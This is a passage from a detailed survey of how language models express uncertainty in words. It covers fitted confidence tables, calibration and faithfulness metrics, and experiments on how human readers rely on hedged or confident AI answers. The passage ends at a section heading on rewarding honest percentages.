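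Duan and colleagues then asked which values would best explain when a model is right. They took 300 questions from each set and gave every expression an adjustable value $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The score of a reply, $c_y$, is the average over the $N_y$ expressions in it. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the fitting procedure looks for the values that minimise the average of

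$$-z\ln c_y-(1-z)\ln(1-c_y),\qquad c_y=\frac{1}{N_y}\sum_i c_i$$

The fitted table raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing the human scale, so that "almost certain" counts as doubtful, would have raised it to 0.59. The improvement therefore comes from ranking the replies differently.

The values for GPT-4o on the science questions differ greatly from the human ones:

| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o | Human table |
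|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| "I think" | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| "almost certain" | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| "very likely" | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| "likely" | 0.000 | 0.655 |

A fitted value equals an observed frequency only if every reply contains one expression, so the last row does not show that GPT-4o is never right when it writes "likely". Duan and colleagues themselves describe a fitted value as confidence, writing that GPT-4o "expresses 0.677 confidence" with "almost certain". With one expression per reply, each value is the share of right answers among the replies that use that expression, because the fit uses the same loss that leads a model to the true frequency in the first stage of training. Several features of the method move the fitted values away from this share or make the share itself unreliable.

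GPT-4o's table for the science questions has 23 expressions but is based on only 300 questions, so some expressions are probably rare. If answers with a certain word are right 80% of the time but the word appears only once in the training questions, there is a one in five chance that its measured accuracy is 0%. With 23 expressions, a few such zeros would be unsurprising. More training data helped, raising AUROC from about 0.52 with 100 examples to 0.60 with 500.

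Because a reply's score is the average of its words' fitted values, a word's value measures how it changes the score when it appears alongside other words. Suppose a model is always right when it uses "I'm sure" alone, and right half the time when it uses "I'm sure" with "likely". The best value for "I'm sure" is 1, so "likely" must have a value of 0 for the mixed replies to average 0.5, even though half the answers that contain "likely" are right.

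**Smoothing.** To steady the values of rare expressions, the method adds a penalty when similar expressions have different values:

$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ is larger for more similar expressions, and $\gamma$ is 0.005. Similarity is measured by overlap in three-item sequences. The items are almost certainly letters, since the phrases are so short. If so, "likely" shares four of six sequences with "unlikely" (0.67) but only four of nine with "very likely" (0.44). For a model that uses all three expressions, the penalty therefore pulls "likely" harder towards "unlikely" than towards "very likely". The pull is weak and matters mainly for expressions with little data of their own.

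The values also follow a pattern that separate track records for each expression would not produce. Every value in GPT-4o's table for the science questions is a multiple of 1/31, to three decimals, and every value in the corresponding table for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a multiple of 1/25. Eight of GPT-4o's expressions, including "very likely", "because" and "can", have the same value, 0.355. A procedure that moved each value in equal steps and then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 would produce this pattern. If that is what happened, the value of 0.000 for "likely" means only that it tied for last among the 23 expressions.

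Values fitted to the same model also differ between question sets. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.760 on the science questions and 0.003 on the medical exam questions. In the medical table, "likely" has a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" has a value of 0.008. Such a large drop in accuracy from adding "highly" is hard to believe.

The fitted tables can still be useful for sorting answers. On the science questions, scoring GPT-4o's hedging words with the fitted table gave an AUROC of 0.700, compared with 0.663 for the probability of its answer's tokens. A table fitted to one model and applied to another's replies gave an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.72, so there is some similarity in how models use these words. The scores need another correction before they can be used as probabilities. Across three question sets, a standard recalibration reduced GPT-4o's average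 ECE from 0.131 to 0.028. A program could use such scores to decide which answers to send to a person for checking, but the scores are poor evidence for the claim in the paper's title that "very likely" means "uncertain".

### Whether a word keeps its accuracy on new questions

A simpler approach is to measure how often answers with a given word are right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* does this for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven question sets that cover general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. The prompt asked for exactly one hedge or other confidence phrase per answer, so the researchers did not have to average over several phrases in one answer. They measured how often answers with each phrase were correct on one batch of questions, then used that rate as the predicted probability that a new answer with the same phrase was correct.

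| Source of the predicted probability | Average ECE, seven models | ECE, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase's record on the same question set | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| The phrase's record on a different question set | 0.177 | 0.118 |
| A percentage that the model states | 0.166 | 0.076 |

A phrase's past accuracy predicts its accuracy about twice as well on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. But the low error in the first row does not prove that the phrases are informative. A table that gave every phrase the model's overall accuracy on that question set would also have a low ECE, just as a forecaster can look calibrated by always stating the base rate.

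The more accurate a model is on a set of questions, the more often its answers with a given hedging phrase are right. Across question sets, the average correlation between the two was 0.76. If a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, its "fairly certain" answers will tend to be right more than 90% of the time on the easy questions and only a little over 60% on the hard ones. The phrase then has no fixed probability and only indicates how likely an answer is to be right compared with the model's answers to similar questions. People do something somewhat similar when they take "likely" to mean a lower probability for a rare event.

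The phrases' ranking by accuracy also changed between question sets. The average rank correlation was 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order on every set. It was still 0.21 when the researchers kept only phrases with at least 100 uses, so the low average was not due to rare phrases, whose accuracy is measured less precisely (the margin of error is about 23 percentage points for ten uses). A difference in difficulty alone can change the order. The correlations between an easier and a harder set of maths problems were 0.38 and 0.26 for two small models.

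The paper seems mistaken in counting it as a failure that only four of the 49 combinations of model and question set had any phrase with an accuracy below 10%. Three of the seven question sets had yes-or-no answers, and the rest gave a few options. A model that guesses between two options is right about half the time, so even a well-calibrated model would rarely have a phrase with such a low accuracy.

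### Seven languages

Nearly all of this work is in English. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese what expressions of confidence meant in their language. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to exam questions that expressed different degrees of confidence, from "I can say with certainty that it's b" to "I guess d". For each of 80 such answers per language, up to ten people gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer.

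To turn these ranges into one distribution per answer, the researchers used beta distributions, the family of curves that Wang and colleagues used for radiologists' phrases. If reader $i$ gives the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and $F$ is the cumulative probability under the curve, the best-fitting curve maximises

$$\sum_i \ln\bigl[F(u_i)-F(l_i)\bigr]$$

A good share of the curve's probability has to fall inside every reader's range, so the curve becomes wide and flat if one reader says 10–20% and another says 60–70%.

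Readers' ranges split into separate groups for 11% of the answers, including 25% of the Japanese answers and about 1% of the Chinese ones. In most of the English and Italian cases a single person disagreed with the rest, but in 8 of the 20 Japanese cases the smaller group had at least two people. Some of those answers had two hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a." The true disagreement may be larger, because the researchers removed three Hindi speakers, two Chinese speakers and one Japanese speaker whose ranges for very confident or very doubtful answers were far from the expected ones. Some of the six may simply have read the phrases differently.

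On average, Italian speakers gave a range of 47% to 69% and Japanese speakers 34% to 60%. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest answers as more confident than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the strongest answers. These differences come from the sentences as well as the readers, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers in each language.

The main test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language and 23 versions of open models from five families. The largest had 32 billion parameters, so none was close to the strongest models of 2026. The prompt for verbal confidence asked for an answer and a hedge. For hedges that no one had rated, a program averaged the distributions of the most similar rated hedges. When the researchers tested this method on rated hedges, its estimates of the central values were off by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

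Across the models, token probabilities had the lowest ECE, followed by repeated sampling, words and stated percentages. Some of the stated percentages were below 25%, which is too low for the most likely of four options. The comparison is slightly unfair to words because Terranova and colleagues scored them with the version of ECE that splits a word across bins, which usually adds a penalty for vagueness. Words still had a lower ECE than stated percentages, but the penalty may explain part of the gap between words and repeated sampling.

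Asking for a hedge also worsened the calibration of the token probabilities, so the request does more than reveal an existing confidence. The ECE of the answer letter's probability averaged 0.11 when the model gave only a letter, and 0.28 when it also had to describe its confidence after seeing five examples.

The order of token probabilities and words changed when five mid-sized models had to answer without seeing the options:

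| | Token probabilities | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| ECE | 0.537 | 0.490 |
| Brier score | 0.489 | 0.405 |
| Brier score for always stating the share that were right | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.564 |

For free answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens, which is open to Lin and colleagues' objection that it measures uncertainty about the wording. Hedging words did better than this average, but both methods scored more than twice as badly as a single constant percentage would have. Some questions, such as "Which of the following is true for all bases?", may have been impossible to answer without their options, and a model that treated them as answerable would look overconfident. The researchers did not test repeated sampling or stated percentages on free answers.

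English had the best calibration of the seven languages, and its lead in ECE was statistically significant over every language except French. Part of the lead came from the models getting more questions right in English, since higher accuracy reduces the error of an overconfident model. When Terranova and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, a difference between languages remained, and it was clearly significant for words elicited without examples. A Hindi speaker who uses one of these models gets more wrong answers than an English speaker, and the model's wording is a worse guide to which answers are likely to be wrong.

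Instruction training made token probabilities and repeated sampling better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of hedging words and percentages, perhaps because a model without this training often fails to give a hedge when asked.

### Answers with no hedge

In the tests so far, models were told to hedge. Without that instruction, models seldom hedged, at least in earlier generations. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave ChatGPT excerpts from news articles and asked where they came from. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its replies. Even if all the hedges were in wrong replies, about 60% of its replies were wrong and unhedged.

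Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had pointed out this reluctance a year earlier in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They listed the phrases that chat models used most often to strengthen or weaken an answer, and measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each phrase. These rates give another table of values for words, based on what people do instead of the number they name. People relied on 96% of the answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% of those that began "It is likely it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

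The scale does not reliably rank phrases in the middle. Readers relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I believe it's" 64% of the time, although most people would probably call the first phrase stronger. Nearly all the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so a 12-point difference could easily be chance. The drop near the bottom is too large to be chance. Readers almost entirely stop relying on a model when it moves from "It is likely" to "I'm not sure, maybe".

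Researchers also have to assign a probability to answers without a hedge. If they treat "It's Canberra" as a claim of 100%, a model that never hedges and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.30. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* instead treats the absence of a hedge as another phrase, and assigns it the model's accuracy on unhedged answers. In the same example, unhedged answers would then count as claims of 70% and the ECE would be zero, but only a reader who knows the model's accuracy could interpret them that way.

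### Words compared with the model's own confidence

Outcome calibration cannot show whether a model hedges because it is unsure or because hedging suits the topic. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured this by comparing a model's hedging with its internal confidence instead of an answer key. Newer models have replaced all the ones they tested, but most later work on faithfulness builds on their method.

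It has two parts. Another language model reads the reply and estimates how probable a reader would think each claim in it, judging by the wording alone. This is the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$. The researchers also sample 20 more answers to the same question and calculate the share that does not contradict the claim, $\text{conf}(A)$. For a reply with $n$ claims,

$$\text{faithfulness}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_A\lvert \text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)\rvert$$

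If a model writes "I think he was born in 1961", the judge rates the wording 0.6, and two of the 20 new answers give a different year, then the confidence is 0.9 and the faithfulness is 0.7.

Averaging faithfulness over all replies would favour models that are usually confident. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which may be 0.95 on easy questions. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence and the bins are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

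With an ordinary prompt, all five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions because none of them hedged. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra achieved the best score, 0.70, on questions about obscure people and things, but it scored only 0.59 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Adding examples of good hedging lowered Gemini Ultra's score on the obscure questions to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63.

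These scores are harder to interpret than they seem. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, but not of one that hedges everything equally. If the decisiveness is always $d$ and the confidence levels have equal weight, the expected score is

$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

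| Strategy, regardless of confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Never hedge (decisiveness 1) | 0.50 |
| Random wording, with decisiveness spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "likely", read as 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Always "about an even chance" (0.5) | 0.75 |

A model could beat Gemini Ultra's 0.70 by putting "likely" in front of every answer, so the score alone cannot establish that a model's hedges follow its confidence. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of their best results and found only a weak relationship. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and they didn't hedge others even though those answers changed from one sample to the next. This is stronger evidence than the scores' closeness to 0.5 for the paper's conclusion that models convey their uncertainty poorly.

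The method also depends on the judge. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, put hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into 300 answers and compared the judge's scores with the survey averages. The scores from the 2024 set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with those averages. With a different judge and prompt, the correlation was 0.67, and it was about the same on 800 longer texts that people had rated. Even the better judge only roughly approximates a human reader, which matters less for an average over thousands of replies than for a single reply.

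With the improved judge, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, including maths, science and common sense, and reached the same conclusion as the 2024 study. A general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Methods for matching confidence to correctness could reduce faithfulness. The two aims conflict when a model repeats the same false answer in every sample.

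Newer models still have the problem. Yona and colleagues put the typical score of leading models in 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7. Liu and Cohan looked for the phrases responsible and, in the two open models they show in detail, found the largest mismatch with human readings in phrases that went with high average confidence. The models seem to use strong wording partly by default, whatever their confidence in the particular answer, but weak wording only when their confidence is low. If so, readers have more reason to believe "I'm not sure" than "I'm confident".

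Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells a model it has good insight into its own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues had found that such prompts raise faithfulness scores, but in all four models Liu and Cohan tested, the average confidence behind different phrases became more similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of these averages fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. A model that hedges more often but less selectively could show both effects, since moderate wording raises the faithfulness score on its own.

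*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) revises the score because many models rarely have low confidence, which leaves some of the ten bins nearly empty. The new version averages only over the range of confidence that a model shows. This makes the estimates steadier but raises the score a model can get when its wording doesn't track its confidence. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.5 and 1 scores 0.75 if it never hedges and 0.875 if its wording always suggests 75%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) reports that training can raise faithfulness, and *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives revised scores of about 0.8 for two small trained models. Those scores need to be compared with what a constant hedge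 would have scored over the same range.

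## Reader experiments: what people believe after reading a model's answer

Reader experiments show people a whole answer, then ask what they believe or have them decide what to do, whereas judge models and tables of word meanings only stand in for a human reader. Someone who says in a survey that "likely" means 70% may assign 90% to a claim that an answer calls "likely" because the explanation sounds expert, or 40% because they distrust chatbots. Many answers contain no probability word, so a survey of word meanings can't predict how readers will judge them. A reader may also act on an answer despite doubting it, because checking takes time.

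### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The largest set of measurements comes from a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all since replaced by newer models. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Each question came with the model's answer and usually an explanation, and the participant estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

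The calibration gap is the ECE of the readers' estimates minus the ECE of the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the AUROC of the model's internal confidence minus the AUROC of the readers' estimates. Both gaps compare how well the readers' estimates and the model's internal confidence predict whether the answer is right.

The discrimination gap was large for the 122 participants who saw the models' default explanations. The models' internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. Despite the small gap for GPT-4o mini, the errors were in opposite directions, since its internal confidence was somewhat too low and readers overestimated its accuracy.

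The choice of questions explains some of this overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' internal confidence was low about as often as it was high, which made the trivia set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who correctly expected 85% on ordinary trivia would have overestimated its accuracy by 22 points. Question selection does not explain the overestimation for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about 50% on both the full exam set and the selected questions.

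### Nine ways to word an answer

The other 179 participants saw answers in nine styles, in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones, and statements without an explanation had about nine words. The style did not depend on the model's actual confidence, so a participant could see "I am sure" on an answer that was little better than a guess.

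For all three models, readers' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", so people respond to such phrases inside a whole answer in the order that surveys would predict. Their estimates also rose with length, from bare statements to short explanations to long ones, but the extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

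The probability a reader attaches to "I am somewhat sure" therefore depends partly on how much text follows it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers process explanations shallowly and treat length as a sign of accuracy. If so, a chatbot that follows a careful hedge with three paragraphs of argument may weaken the hedge.

Telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure sometimes changed its argument as well as its tone. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they have the same velocity. The "not sure" explanation included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, and a short version ended with a different answer. Readers may have lowered their estimates because of such reasoning as well as the uncertain wording.

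### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence $p$. Their rule uses two thresholds:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. The researchers simulated this rule instead of having participants use a system that followed it. They kept only the existing estimates for which the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would have chosen.

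| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE, readers, default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE, readers, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, readers, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, readers, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording closed about a third to two thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same estimates they reported. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the GPT-3.5 readers had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, still better than with the default explanations.

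Brevity may also explain part of the improvement in ECE, though an additional experiment with 81 people makes this less likely. Some of the matched answers were short and bare, which lowers readers' estimates whatever the wording, and these readers had been overestimating. In the additional experiment, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, with no deliberate change in length. The matched wording gave similar results (AUROC of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2).

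According to a summary from UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, adding uncertainty phrasing can help users "better gauge accuracy". This is true only if the phrasing depends on the model's confidence. When it did not, readers were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than they had been with default explanations.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. After judging each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants gave their own, and in 82% of cases they chose the same option as the model. If a model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and there are three other options, each of those has a 20% chance on average, so a reader with no knowledge of the subject should keep the model's answer. When participants switched to another option, they were right 33% of the time,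 compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or leave the question unanswered.

### Hedges and the decision to check

*I’m Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most had access to "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. Four of its eight answers were wrong. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

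| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, general hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges, while general hedges had smaller, non-significant effects. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters, but the evidence is limited because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. However, participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system than those who saw general hedges.

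Because chance decided where the hedges went, they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They could still raise accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution paid off. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, the losses would outweigh the gains once its accuracy $a$ satisfied

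$$3.0a > 8.4(1-a)$$

which happens above about 74%. For general hedges, which cost 11.7 points and gained 15.2, the break-even accuracy is about 57%. Many current systems are more accurate than that on ordinary questions, so hedges scattered at random would probably make their users less accurate. A hedge has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to be worth its cost.

Even a well-placed hedge only partly offsets the harm of a wrong answer. When the AI gave a wrong answer with a first-person hedge, participants answered 52% of questions correctly. People without the AI got about 65% of the same questions right, mostly by searching the web. The hedge prompted some checking, as the share of answers for which people reported searching the web themselves rose from 23% to 34%.

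Participants also disagreed about why the AI hedged. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer has little reason to lower their estimate that the answer is correct, whatever probability they would assign the phrase in a survey.

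### The same readers in two languages

Reliance can also change with the language of the answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilingual speakers. Participants saw a hard geography question from *Relying on the Unreliable*, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", and the opening of a reply ("I think it's...") without the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Each person did this for 30 questions in each language.

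Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share of such answers that were wrong. They call the result "overreliance risk". The figures for GPT-4o were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
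| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk of relying on a wrong answer is 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. GPT-4o's higher error rate in Japanese explains more of this difference (a factor of 1.3) than people's greater reliance does (a factor of 1.2). GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak, but participants partly discounted the extra hedges and relied on hedged answers more than they did in English.

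The word "overreliance" may be misleading here, because 89% of the strongly worded answers in English were right, and relying on them is sensible if mistakes do little harm and looking everything up takes time. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia, so the product of the two does not describe any single set of questions.

The numbers people assign to an answer do not by themselves show how much they will rely on it. Japanese speakers in this study relied heavily on strongly worded answers, although the Japanese speakers Terranova and colleagues surveyed gave such answers lower numbers than most other groups did. The two studies used different people and sentences, so they do not contradict each other. One possible explanation is that hedging is so common in Japanese that a reader can recognise a phrase as weak without treating it as a warning.

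### Percentages instead of words

A percentage spares readers from having to interpret a word. None of these experiments compared words with numbers for the same answers at the same confidence, but the results for matched wording suggest how much a number could add. A reader who adopted GPT-3.5's internal confidence would have an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.69 and 0.15 for the three matched phrases. That gain would be worthwhile, but smaller than the gain from matching the words. It also assumes that the reader sees the internal confidence. The percentages that models write in their answers are often bunched near 100 and could be less informative than three well-chosen phrases.

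*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people followed correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often once they could see the AI's confidence levels. Practice may have helped, because the experiment compared an earlier phase with a later one, but a group given a different aid changed little between the same phases.

Showing a model's uncertainty in more detail does not always help readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on where to show it. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

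Readers may also like a format for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Xu, Song and Lee reported in 2025 that a medium level of uncertainty in a model's wording did better than high or low uncertainty on all their measures, regardless of the model's accuracy. A developer who followed that result alone could put the same mild, uninformative hedge on every answer. In its design guidance, Microsoft cites Kim and colleagues in support of first-person uncertainty. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that...", a numerical format that their experiment did not test. Microsoft does warn that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with the product's users.

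### Learning from outcomes

People can learn to correct an AI's percentages if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was correct and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the percentage was the only useful clue. The simulated AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns:

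| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, most people had learned to discount an overconfident AI about as well as they could use the standard AI. Reversed confidence was harder to interpret, and 44% of the people in that group never learned to do it well.

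Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two quantities. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ the participant's estimate that it is right, then

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its confidence. After each outcome, the participant adjusts both in proportion to how wrong the estimate was. At the start, $b$ was about 0.6, so participants treated "50%" as roughly 65%. In the overconfident group, $b$ fell to −1.9, and participants came to treat "50%" as about 13%.

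This task was much easier than learning to interpret a chatbot. Confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence in the exam and trivia experiments. Feedback was also instant and complete.

Without feedback, people may not learn that an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, a since-withdrawn OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to defend an assigned answer as persuasively as possible. For the first four questions, it defended only right answers, only wrong ones, or two of each.

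In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's first answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always been right with before, and 61% of those it had always been wrong with. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, because these were the questions the students had been least sure about. In their main results across the experiments, helpful models persuaded people 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% when people received feedback. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to prefer the helpful model.

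The conversations also made people much surer without making them more accurate. On the fifth question in the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. A model told to argue for falsehoods is an extreme case, but the result fits the earlier study, where longer explanations also raised readers' confidence and did not help them spot errors.

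These two studies show that people can learn how to treat a percentage or how reliable an adviser is overall. Neither tested whether readers can learn how often a particular model is right when it says "likely" or "I'm fairly sure", and it seems no other study has either. This is probably harder to learn, because a chatbot uses many such phrases and the accuracy of each varies by subject. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) adds that feedback can fail by leaving a person's stated belief unchanged, changing it too little, or changing it without affecting how much the person relies on the AI.

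### Readers who know the subject

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and the researchers chose questions that participants could not easily answer. These readers had little basis for judging an answer except how it sounded. The results therefore probably overstate how much wording and length influence an expert, who can also judge the content. They may understate how useful a well-placed hedge can be, because an expert alerted to a doubtful answer is more likely to correct it.

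Self-rated knowledge made little difference in the GPT-3.5 experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the calibration of the two groups was almost identical. But participants rated their own knowledge, and expecting to do well on school-level questions does not make someone an expert.

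Professional readers can be misled too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians whose work included assessing skin conditions. They made 736 paired decisions with a language model's help, and the invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The help improved the physicians' accuracy but also led to false reliance. Following the model was usually a good policy, because it was right on 86% of the questions eligible for the study, and the harm came from the cases where it was wrong. The experiment tested physicians' reliance on answers and sources, but not how they would respond to a diagnosis qualified with "probably".

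In everyday use, signals other than hedges also affect how much readers trust an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support a claim poorly. It notes that logs of real conversations record what users write next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. Experiments can measure those beliefs, but usually for questions in which participants have no stake. Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they ask about their own symptoms.

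## Interventions: training and rewording models to improve their probability statements

Readers respond to a model's wording whether or not it reflects the chance that the answer is right. Improving readers' estimates of that chance means changing the wording, the confidence behind it, or both. Some methods fit a model's percentages to known correct answers, some fit its hedges to its internal confidence, and some train it on the reactions of a simulated reader. Others rewrite the model's answers without changing the model. Depending on its target, a method narrows the gap between the observed frequency and the model's number ($f-m$), the gap between the model's number and the reader's ($m-r$), or the sum of the two ($f-r$).

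### Correcting percentages afterwards

The cheapest remedy is to correct a model's percentages after it has produced them. Platt scaling, which Yeh and colleagues use as one step of a longer method, converts a probability $p$ to log-odds and adjusts it with two constants:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = w\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

The researcher chooses $w$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities $p'$ fit the known answers to a set of questions. With $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, for example, 90% becomes 65% and 60% becomes 43%.

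This correction can remove consistent overconfidence and so narrow $f-m$. It doesn't change AUROC, because a positive $w$ keeps the probabilities in the same order. If a model writes "95%" beside both right and wrong answers, the correction gives them all the same lower number. The constants may also work only for the kind of question that the researcher used to fit them.

### Rewarding honest percentages

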